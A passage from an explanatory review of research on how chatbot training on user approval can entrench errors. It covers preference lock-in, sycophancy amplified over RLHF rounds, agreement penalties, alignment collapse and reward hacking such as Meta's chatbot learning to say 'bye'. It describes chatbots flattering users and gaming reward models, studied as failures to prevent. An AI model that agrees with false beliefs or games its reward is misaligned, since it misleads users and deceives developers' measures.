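| Round | Share of output giving A | Preference weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 69% | 65% |
| 6 | 82% | 76% |
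| 8 | 94% | 88% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% |

If the model and its users lean 55 to 45 towards B instead, the same numbers apply to B. In the case that favours A, the lock-in theorem guarantees the outcome only from round seven, when A has 89% of the output, but the equations give the same outcome from the 55/45 start.

One answer can take over even if users' preferences don't drift. If preferences stayed at 55 to 45, A would still pass 95% of the output, but it would take 28 rounds instead of nine. The more important effect of drift is that the model's early output can determine which answer wins. Suppose the model starts by giving A only 10% of the time, while users still prefer it 55 to 45. A slowly wins if preferences are fixed, but if they drift, one round of seeing mostly B cuts the preference weight on A to 33%, and B wins.

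### Reference data as a remedy

Wei and colleagues prove that if enough of each training batch comes from outside the loop, the system has only one resting point and reaches it from any start. In the two-answer example, if the reference data contain equal amounts of A and B, the threshold is one third of each batch. When reference data make up 20% of the batch, there are still two resting points, and the model ends up giving its early favourite 81% of the time. When they make up half, the model returns to 50/50 from either start.

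The theorem sets a far stricter condition, η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). For the same example, it guarantees a single resting point only if more than 99.7% of the data are reference data. At τ = 5, the value in the researchers' main experiments, the guarantee holds only if no more than about one training example in ten billion comes from users' picks.

In practice, much less reference data was enough to keep the output balanced. In the main image experiment, the model generated 10,000 pictures per round in ten categories, and simulated users following the choice rule above selected the training images. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes and the developer added no reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. With 90% reference data,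 the categories stayed close to equal in both cases. With 50%, aeroplanes still made up about half of the output.

The result also held for text. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news stories in four categories. Without reference data, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output within ten rounds when the simulated users preferred sports, and science and technology stories took over when the users preferred those.

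These experiments provide little evidence about drifting preferences, however. The researchers set δ to 0.01, so at least 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. The users also started with all their preference on one category. A model trained for users with fixed tastes would have moved in the same direction. In the runs with 90% reference data, the outputs had become similar but the preferences were still far apart, so the system had not yet reached a common equilibrium.

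Wei and colleagues also give a method for choosing reference data that keeps certain items above a minimum share at the lowest cost. They set a minimum of 8% for four image categories. When reference data chosen this way made up a third of the data, all four categories ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. An even mix of all ten categories left all four below 8%, even when it made up half of the data. The method worked less well on text, where world news reached 14% of the output instead of the intended 15%.

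The model does not specify which item is true. If A is false, the balanced reference data in the example reduce it from nearly all of the output to half. If half of each batch came from a reference set containing only one item, the other item would be eliminated, whether or not it was true. With reference data, the outcome therefore depends on whoever chose the data rather than on the system's history.

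### When a trait survives retraining

The equations assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. Under this assumption, it makes no difference whether the developer continues training the last model or starts again from the original. In practice, this choice can matter a great deal. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained each new version on the previous version's output.

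When each version imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 trials that used documents for training. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the main version of this experiment, they treated the latest version's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The trait grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, if training continued from the latest version, but it mostly stopped growing if each round restarted from the original model.

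The preference here was also built in, with no human raters. Roe and colleagues included sycophancy among their seven traits but left it out of the preference experiments. Their result suggests that a developer can weaken the loop by going back to an earlier model before adding new feedback.

The loop may include models other than the developer's own. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two models that learn from each other's output also converge to a single stable point if both use enough real data.

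### From one user to a population

Wei and colleagues assume that all users share one preference. Qiu and colleagues instead model many people who are trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes their own new measurement of it, with random error. The people never talk to each other, but they all consult one chatbot, which learns from their beliefs and reports a combined estimate to them.

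Two numbers control how far they trust each other. The chatbot gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it as a tenth as precise as it claims to be. If there are N − 1 people and one chatbot, everything depends on whether

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

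is greater than 1. This is the factor by which confidence grows on a round trip from the people to the chatbot and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, it is 0.81, so recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually dominate. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21. Recycled confidence then grows exponentially, and new measurements can't keep up with it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges to the true value if the factor is at most 1, and has zero probability of doing so if the factor is greater. In the second case, people become ever more confident in an estimate that depends mainly on their early measurements.

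An estimate counts as "false" here if it misses the true value by any amount. If 100 people made independent errors, the average of their early measurements would typically miss by no more than about a tenth of one person's usual error. The larger problem is that they would be unreasonably sure of that average and unable to improve it. If they had all started with the same misconception, the error could be much larger.

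Crossing the threshold may also be harder than the example suggests. A chatbot that averaged its users' beliefs, without adding up their confidence, would give each user a weight of 1/(N − 1). The factor would then equal λ₂ for any number of users, so lock-in would occur only if people trusted the chatbot more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to fall as groups get larger.

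The next simulation used ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert, who read all their opinions and sent back a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, they began evenly balanced and ended at about 0.9.

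The simulated people and the expert were all copies of the same language model, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's own biases. The model also wasn't retrained during the simulation, so beliefs changed only through the text each copy read. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the simulation couldn't show a group converging on a factual error.

### The evidence from WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is high if two concepts picked at random from users' messages are usually far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts related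 to morality, politics or religion.

If the feedback loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each model update. The first prediction had mixed support, since on the main measure diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The second did better. The researchers looked for a sudden change in the trend on the day the website switched to a new version, since most other influences on users change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates for which they had data, though the result for one of them was less consistent on other measures.

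They also analysed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but the effect was statistically significant for only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

This is early evidence for one part of the loop. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why diversity dropped when the model was updated. They don't know whether the new versions had learned from these particular users, and assume only that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general. A new version might also change what people use it for without changing what they think. A population can lose diversity by giving up false beliefs as well as by adopting them.

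Whether a population converges also depends on what else influences its members. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt their style to a language model. If they all adapt to the same standard and are rewarded for it, the differences between them shrink exponentially. If each writer is drawn towards a different style, the differences persist, however long they all use the same language model. The more weight writers give to the shared standard, the less diversity remains. The paper is about style, but beliefs might behave similarly if people keep sources of evidence that the chatbot doesn't control.

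### A belief with two resting points

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, return to a single user and describe her belief as a quantity that changes continuously. Let H be the log-odds that she assigns to a delusional view, so that H = 0 means 50%. In the simplest case, where she has no natural lean towards either view,

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H),

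where sinh(H) = (e^H − e^(−H))/2. The first term is the pull of the feedback loop. Its strength, a, is the degree to which the chatbot echoes her, multiplied by how much she loves flattery. The second term is her own tendency to return to an undecided state, with strength r.

When H is small, sinh(H) is almost equal to H, so the right-hand side is about (a − 2r)H. If a is less than 2r, her belief returns to 50%. If a is greater than 2r, any slight lean grows until her belief settles at one of two stable states. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, these are about 90% and 10%. If she leans towards one view to begin with, the condition becomes more complicated, but two stable states can still exist.

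Outside evidence adds a constant push. In the same example, suppose she has settled at 90% and reliable evidence begins to push her back. At a strength of 0.5, the push lowers her belief only to 87%. Her belief falls gradually to about 80% as the push grows to 0.9. Just beyond that, the upper resting point disappears and her belief drops to about 8%. If the evidence then stops, her belief stays near 10%. Moderate evidence may therefore seem useless even when slightly more would change her mind permanently.

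The chatbot can undermine this remedy by choosing which evidence to show. If it selects true reports in proportion to how strongly the user already believes something, the evidence adds to a instead of countering it. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed the same danger in truthful replies. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for it by starting several conversations in which the user is nearly undecided but leans slightly in a different direction each time. A chatbot that offers conflicting evidence across these conversations may be sycophantic.

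The two models differ in how certain the user becomes. In Chandra and colleagues' model, every validating reply counts as new evidence, so her confidence can grow without limit. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, her scepticism limits her confidence. With r = 0.5, her confidence settles at 99% only if a is almost 11 times the threshold. Neither group fitted its model to data from real users, so it isn't clear which is more realistic.

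### What a joint model would need

Each model follows one part of the loop and holds another part fixed or leaves it out:

| Model | What changes in users | What changes in the system | Is there a true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | One person's belief | Nothing, since the rate of sycophancy is fixed | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | One shared preference | The output, through retraining | No |
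| Qiu and colleagues | Many people's beliefs | The chatbot's belief, but not how it treats people | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | One person's belief | Nothing, since the strength of the echo is fixed | Yes |

Joining them would first require a rule for how users' ratings change the next model's rate of sycophancy, π. Chandra and colleagues choose that rate, although approval training can raise it. Even a small change could matter. An update that raised π from 0.1 to 0.2 would take it past 1/6, the value at which false beliefs begin to sustain themselves, and the developer would see only a slightly more agreeable chatbot.

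A joint model would also have to separate a chatbot's answers from its habit of agreeing with users. If users are evenly split over the flu shot, their preferences cancel out in Wei and colleagues' equations and neither answer gains. But both sides may still reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

Conversations also move much faster than retraining, so by the time the chatbot is updated, many users may already have settled into their beliefs, and their ratings will reflect those beliefs. New users who have not yet been influenced also keep arriving. None of the four models includes this turnover, so they can't be used to estimate how many newcomers are needed to keep the ratings informative.

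Finally, a joint model would need new evidence from both the users and the developer. Users in Qiu and colleagues' model keep measuring the world for themselves, and the developer in Wei and colleagues' model keeps adding reference data. A joint model would have to describe how accurate each source is. It would also need realistic values for how quickly preferences drift, how much people trust a chatbot and how strongly ratings change the next version. In the models described here, researchers chose these values for their simulations or left them as symbols.

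## Does training on approval create the bias, and does retraining remove it?

Models of a single conversation take the chatbot's rate of sycophancy as given, but training determines it. Shapira and colleagues work out how a bias in annotators' choices passes into the reward model and then into the chatbot's replies. Their analysis covers one round of training, and repeating that round shows how a mild preference for agreement can become almost total. Whether fresh feedback would stop this depends on whether the error lies in the reward model or in the people whose ratings it predicts.

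### How one round changes the replies

Without RLHF's penalty for moving away from the base model (the model as it stood before this training), the chatbot would end up giving only the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. With the penalty, the developer looks for the policy that, for each prompt, maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. β is the optimisation pressure (not the β of the convergence theorem). A higher β gives the penalty less weight.

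This problem has an exact solution, which real training algorithms approximate. If r(y) is the reward for reply y, then

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's replies, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. Each reply gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Wei and colleagues' equation for users who choose among many candidates has the same form, with users' choosiness in place of optimisation pressure.

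Suppose a chatbot answers a false claim by agreeing 40% of the time and correcting the user 60% of the time. Agreement earns a reward 0.5 higher than correction, and the optimisation pressure is 2. Agreement then gets e^(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 times the weight of correction, and its new share is

0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6) = 64%.

### When agreement gains

A real chatbot can agree or disagree in many ways, and some of them earn more than others. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of agreeing replies rises exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the weight e^(βr), which means that agreeing replies tend to be the heavily weighted ones. If every reply either agrees or corrects, the change in the share is

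p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where p is the base model's share of agreeing replies, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72/1.69 = 0.24, the rise from 40% to 64%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base model almost always gives the same kind of reply. A model that knows the facts and agrees with a false claim only 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time after the same round. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model nearly eliminates the effect. That conclusion holds for one round, but if a developer ran five rounds, each starting from the latest model with the same reward gap, the model would agree with the false claim 60% of the time.

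At low pressure, the direction of the change depends only on average rewards, so agreement becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of correction. At high pressure, the best replies of each kind matter most. Suppose every agreeing reply receives a reward of 1, while one correction in ten receives 3 and the rest receive nothing, so that corrections average 0.3. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement has the higher average weight (1.65 against 1.35) and becomes more common. At a pressure of 2, correction becomes more common because the few excellent corrections raise its average weight to 41, against 7.4 for agreement. Similarly, a few flattering replies with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement more common at high pressure even if corrections have the higher average reward.

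### How annotators' bias enters the reward

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias by averaging, across these pairs, the log-odds that annotators will prefer the agreeing reply. If annotators' choices fit the reward-model formula exactly, this average equals the gap in average reward. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to annotators choosing the agreeing reply 62% of the time, so a fairly modest bias is enough to produce the example.

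Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower reward on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly below zero, so its average reward is lower than that of corrections. If annotators' choices don't fit the formula, the reward model can only approximate them, and a small bias may even produce a reward gap in the opposite direction.

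Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a dispute would not remove the bias, because annotators can favour agreement with either side.

### What the reward models preferred

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

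The reward models gave corrective replies the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar across the reward models, and slightly higher when the user had challenged an answer than when the user had suggested one.

The researchers next tested whether stronger optimisation moves replies in the direction of the gap. They used best-of-N selection, which generates N replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. With N = 8, a reply that beats all others becomes eight times as likely, while a reply of median score falls to a sixteenth of its original probability. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

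The test supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the gap, but the size of the gap is less certain. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and a reward model might give higher scores just for an encouraging tone. Commercial developers also use larger reward models and private data, so the 30% to 40% range may not apply to their systems.

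### From one round to three

If the developer repeats the example's round from the original model with the same reward model, agreement ends at 64% again. If each round starts from the latest model instead, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 2.72 per round, so the share rises from 64% to 83%, then to 93%, and continues toward 100%. Three rounds at a pressure of 2 have the same effect as one round at a pressure of 6. Limiting how far the model may move in each round therefore doesn't limit the total change.

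This is biased convergence to a single wrong endpoint. Any chatbot that sometimes agrees with users and sometimes corrects them will end up always agreeing, as long as the reward gap persists. This also matches the pattern Roe and colleagues found with a built-in preference, where traits grew reliably only when training continued from the latest version.

### The agreement penalty

The rise would stop if the developer took away the advantage of agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does this:

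1. Subtract an amount λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false claim.
2. The average weight of those replies falls from m₁ to m₁e^(−βλ), while the average weight of corrections stays at m₀.
3. The share of agreement stays at the base model's level when the two averages are equal, so m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀.
4. Taking logarithms gives λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is already below m₀, no penalty is necessary.

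In the example, λ is 0.5, equal to the reward gap. Since every agreeing reply loses the same amount of reward, training still favours clear and helpful replies over poor ones, both among agreeing replies and among corrections. Of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

The table shows the share of agreeing replies when each round starts from the latest model.

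| Round | No penalty | Penalty of 0.4 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 83% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 93% | 55% | 40% |

A penalty that is slightly too small slows the rise in agreement with false claims but doesn't stop it. Even a penalty of exactly the right size only keeps agreement at the base model's rate, so a chatbot that agreed with 40% of false claims before training will still agree with 40% afterwards.

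To apply the penalty, the developer needs two things that approval ratings do not provide. The first is knowledge of which users hold a false belief, because penalising all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. The second is a reliable detector of agreement, such as another language model acting as a judge. Agreement is often implicit, as when a chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction, and a detector could easily miss it. Training against a detector with such gaps would reward the chatbot for agreeing in ways that go undetected.

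Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all false claims. This holds the average rate of sycophancy steady but lets the rate rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, so its effect on the quality of replies is unknown. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports that when biases accompanied better replies, existing methods could not fully remove them without lowering quality.

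### The case for retraining the reward model

So far the reward has stayed the same from round to round, but in practice developers often collect new comparisons of the latest model's replies and retrain the reward model on them. This should help with over-optimisation, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while people would like its replies less.

The evidence that retraining helps comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model, with 410 million parameters, through four rounds of feedback and optimisation. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for the human judge, choosing between replies, and a small reward model learned from its choices. The researchers could then compare the small reward model's scores with the gold model's.

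In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, and the small reward model's scores were closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained.

Two choices made the most difference. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most reliable. A policy that continued from the latest version sometimes failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

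In Hardt's analysis of language models, keeping old data slowed correction, and most of that data was text from earlier versions of the models. Here the old data were judgements by a judge whose standards never changed, so they remained useful. Early ratings from real users might also be useful, because they would record what people thought before the chatbot influenced them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, also favour updating the reward. They trained models for creative writing and role-play, tasks with no single right answer, and found that a fixed scoring system gradually stopped distinguishing between replies. Every five training steps, their method proposes changes to the scoring system, tests them on the same recent replies and keeps the current system if none is better. This reduced reward hacking and improved quality by 2.1 points on a writing benchmark and 4.8 points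 on a role-play benchmark. Language models did the judging in this case too.

These results show that retraining can make a reward model match a fixed judge, but not that it brings the judge's preferences closer to the truth. If the judge preferred agreement 62% of the time, each retrained reward model would estimate the 0.5 bonus for agreement more accurately. But a policy that continued training from its latest version each round would still agree more often, going from 64% to 83% and then 93%.

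### How honest feedback can still entrench an error

Retraining can also fail when the feedback is entirely truthful, because the policy determines which replies receive it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and produces data that fail to correct them. (This Gauthier is not the one who studied X's feed.) By the time retraining corrects the reward model's score for one kind of overrated reply, the policy may have shifted to another.

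Changing the policy has two effects on its reward. It changes which replies the current reward model scores, and it changes the data that will train the next reward model. Ordinary training accounts only for the first. Gauthier and colleagues call the second "parameter steering" and show that a policy which took it into account would in effect maximise

current reward + g · I(y).

I(y), the influence of reply y, is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if y had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction in which moving those parameters would raise the policy's average reward fastest. Truthful feedback on an overrated reply will lower the reward model's score for it, so the second term will usually be negative. This gives a far-sighted policy, but not a short-sighted one, a reason to avoid overrated replies.

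Gauthier and colleagues also prove that short-sighted training can settle on a bad policy in a simplified case. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose replies vary in warmth and accuracy, and the best reply scores 2 on each and is worth 10. Other replies are worth 10 × e^(−0.3D), where D is the squared distance from the best one. The reward model uses a weighted sum of the two scores, starting with some weight on warmth and none on accuracy. The policy maximises this reward minus a penalty for extreme replies, equal to a tenth of the sum of the two squared scores.

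The policy produces warm replies with zero accuracy because accuracy is not rewarded. Raters honestly report what those replies are worth, but their ratings contain no information about the value of accuracy, so its weight stays at zero. The weight on warmth changes until the reward model correctly predicts the value of the policy's reply. The process stops at a warmth of 3.2, where the reply is worth only 2.0. Even with zero accuracy, a reply with a warmth of 2 would have been worth 3.0.

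If the reward model had started with equal weights on warmth and accuracy, the process would have stopped at a reply worth 4.1. The stopping point therefore depends on the initial reward model, even though the feedback was truthful in every round. The stopping point is performatively stable and self-confirming because the reward model makes no error on the only reply that receives feedback.

A real language model varies its replies, so some would be accurate enough to show that accuracy is valuable. A larger reward model can also represent people's preferences more faithfully. In simulations with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found that enlarging the reward model from 32 to 256 units per layer largely eliminated the collapse. Training on the full history of feedback also brought the policy close to the best answer, whereas keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably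 help. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping all the comparisons worked best. Both papers suggest that retraining works well with a capable reward model and plenty of varied feedback, but can fail without them.

### Making the policy look ahead

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing steering term to the policy's objective. Calculating the term exactly is too expensive for a large model. A simpler version uses

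−(predicted reward − true value) × S,

where S measures how easily training can change the prediction. Suppose one reply has a predicted reward of 5 but is worth 3, while another has a predicted reward of 4 and is worth 4. Ordinary training prefers the first. With S = 1 and the correction at full strength, their scores become 3 and 4, so training prefers the second.

A developer doesn't usually know the true value, so the "lookahead" version uses the reward model's last update to estimate the error. If the update lowered a reply's score, the earlier score was probably too high. In the researchers' language-model experiment, this estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

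That experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round the policy wrote eight replies, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences in place of people. Another language model then compared the trained versions' answers to 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

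| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first version consulted the simulated judge while choosing among the eight replies, an advantage a real developer would lack. Part of its success may come from this extra information rather than foresight. The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its lead was small. On the 59 questions that involved deception or sycophancy, it won 21 comparisons and lost 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

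Some of the first version's wins also came from caution. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, the ordinary model said about 2%, while the corrected one declined to answer. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

FPO corrects for the policy's influence on the reward model, but not for its influence on people. Once users believe a false answer, their ratings match the reward model's high score for it, so the estimated error is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect.

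### How sampling causes collapse or oscillation

The choice of replies to compare can affect the outcome of training even if people's preferences never change. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. IPO favours replies with a high average win rate against the other replies in the sample.

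Suppose people prefer a correction to an agreeing reply 55% of the time and to an irrelevant reply 60% of the time. They prefer the agreeing reply to the irrelevant one 95% of the time. Correction therefore beats both alternatives head to head. But if 80% of the sampled replies are irrelevant and the rest are split evenly between correction and agreement, agreement has an average win rate of 86% and correction only 59%, so training favours agreement. If only 2% are irrelevant, correction leads by 53% to 48%. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling always ranks first a reply that beats every other head to head, although for each set of preferences some way of sampling does.

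They then let the policy influence its own next round in two ways. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference model that anchors training follows the latest policy. A second number, λ, is the share of comparisons that use the latest policy's replies. (This λ has nothing to do with the agreement penalty.)

In the three-round example, α is 1 because each round starts from the latest model. With α = 0, agreement stays at 64%. With a reference halfway between the original and latest models, agreement settles at 83%, and with α = 0.9 it settles above 99.9%. Moving the reference most of the way to the latest model therefore gives almost the same result as moving it all the way.

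Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people's preferences rank the answers consistently, with wider gaps between answers further apart in the ranking, then the policy eventually gives only the answer people like best when α = 1. For smaller α, the policy's answers become more concentrated as βλ/(1 − α) increases.

Preferences may also form a cycle. Some people might prefer a gentle correction to a blunt one, agreement to a gentle correction, and a blunt correction to agreement, because each comparison draws attention to a different quality. If each answer beats the next with probability 0.5 + a, training keeps circling and never settles when

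α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

With a = 0.2 and all comparisons drawn from the latest policy, this happens when the pressure exceeds about 8.7 with a fixed reference model, or about 3.8 with α = 0.9. With α = 1, it happens at any positive pressure. A developer might see such a chatbot become more agreeable after one update and less so after the next, and conclude that the problem is solved. A fixed reference model, lower pressure and more comparisons from outside the loop all make training more stable.

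The researchers simulated these equations using preferences built from human ratings of real replies, with four candidate replies per prompt. They did not train a language model. The preferences were consistently ordered in 4,924 cases and formed cycles in 118, so collapse may be the more common danger. As the theory predicts, higher values of α or βλ led to more concentrated policies in the ordered cases and larger swings in the cyclic ones.

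### Who rates, and when

If a shared judge's bias survives retraining, the developer has to look at where the ratings come from. Shapira and colleagues say a rater might prefer an agreeing reply to a true one either because they like its supportive tone or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because the person who made the mistake then also rates the reply.

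A simple calculation shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose people who share a misconception choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If a fifth of independent annotators share the misconception, the annotators choose the agreeing reply in 40% of comparisons, and one round of training at a pressure of 2 would cut the share of agreeing replies from 40% to 23%. If the users who hold the misconception do the rating, they choose the agreeing reply in 80% of comparisons, and the same round would raise its share from 40% to 91%.

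That paper does not test the conjecture. A first test could train a model on simulated users' ratings, which would take few resources. If the conjecture is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is riskier than training on comparisons by independent annotators. But independent annotators would still pass on errors that most people share, and they know less than the user about whether advice suited her circumstances.

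The timing of a rating also matters, because a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot may have created that expectation. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely assures a customer that a laptop has the port she needs. She will rate the assistant highly that day and poorly when the laptop arrives. With hindsight feedback, the developer asks for the rating after the outcome is known.

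Waiting for real outcomes is slow. In 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows raters a plausible simulated outcome before they rate the advice. This removes the delay, but the simulated outcomes are only as reliable as the model that produces them.

Hindsight works best when a bad answer leads to a visibly bad result, such as a laptop without the right port. Suppose the woman with doubts about the flu shot skips it, and one in ten unvaccinated people catches flu that winter. She then has a nine in ten chance of staying well and having no reason to regret the advice. If she does stay well, her rating in the spring may be even higher than in the autumn, since she will also have spent several more months talking to a chatbot that agrees with her. To learn that the advice was bad, the developer would have to compare many people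 who followed it with many who did not.

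## How does this differ from ordinary reward hacking?

Ordinary reward hacking exploits ratings that fail to reflect what users think of a reply. Biased convergence can happen even when the ratings reflect users' opinions accurately, because the chatbot may have shaped those opinions.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the developer wants, from the proxy, the imperfect reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. This can happen whenever the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and the paper calls such rewards "hackable".

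Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, a better and a worse choice of rooms sometimes get the same score, but the worse choice never scores higher.

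That safety disappears if the robot can also choose between rooms at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that the two rewards are then hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them never varies. Almost every practical reward is therefore hackable, and later definitions depend on whether optimisation does damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that tracks the true reward under the original policy. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition formally, requiring that the best policy for the proxy earn less true reward than the policy training started from.

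### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta's experiment with heart reactions contains a clear case of reward hacking. Han and colleagues found that the word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the ordinary chatbot, 2.0% of those from a version with a small weight on hearts, and 2.8% of those from the version with the heaviest weight. The last version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

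The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving, because Meta's users often leave a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the reward model learned to give farewells a high score. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This could happen without anyone's opinions changing. The proxy was based on a wrong interpretation of hearts, so a better proxy should help. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among replies that a separate reward model rates as very helpful. A goodbye would pass that check after "thanks, that's all", but not in the middle of a question.

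### When the approval is genuine

The case of the woman who doubts the flu shot differs from ordinary reward hacking. After months with an agreeable chatbot, she sincerely approves of its next warning about the shot, and her thumbs-up records that approval correctly, so checking whether she meant it would not change the rating.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of a system that acts step by step and earns a reward at each step. A DR-MDP lets the person who judges the actions change as well. It has five parts:

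- S is the set of situations that can arise.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects her judgement, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
- R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. There is one for every state, so the same action can earn different rewards from the same person at different times.

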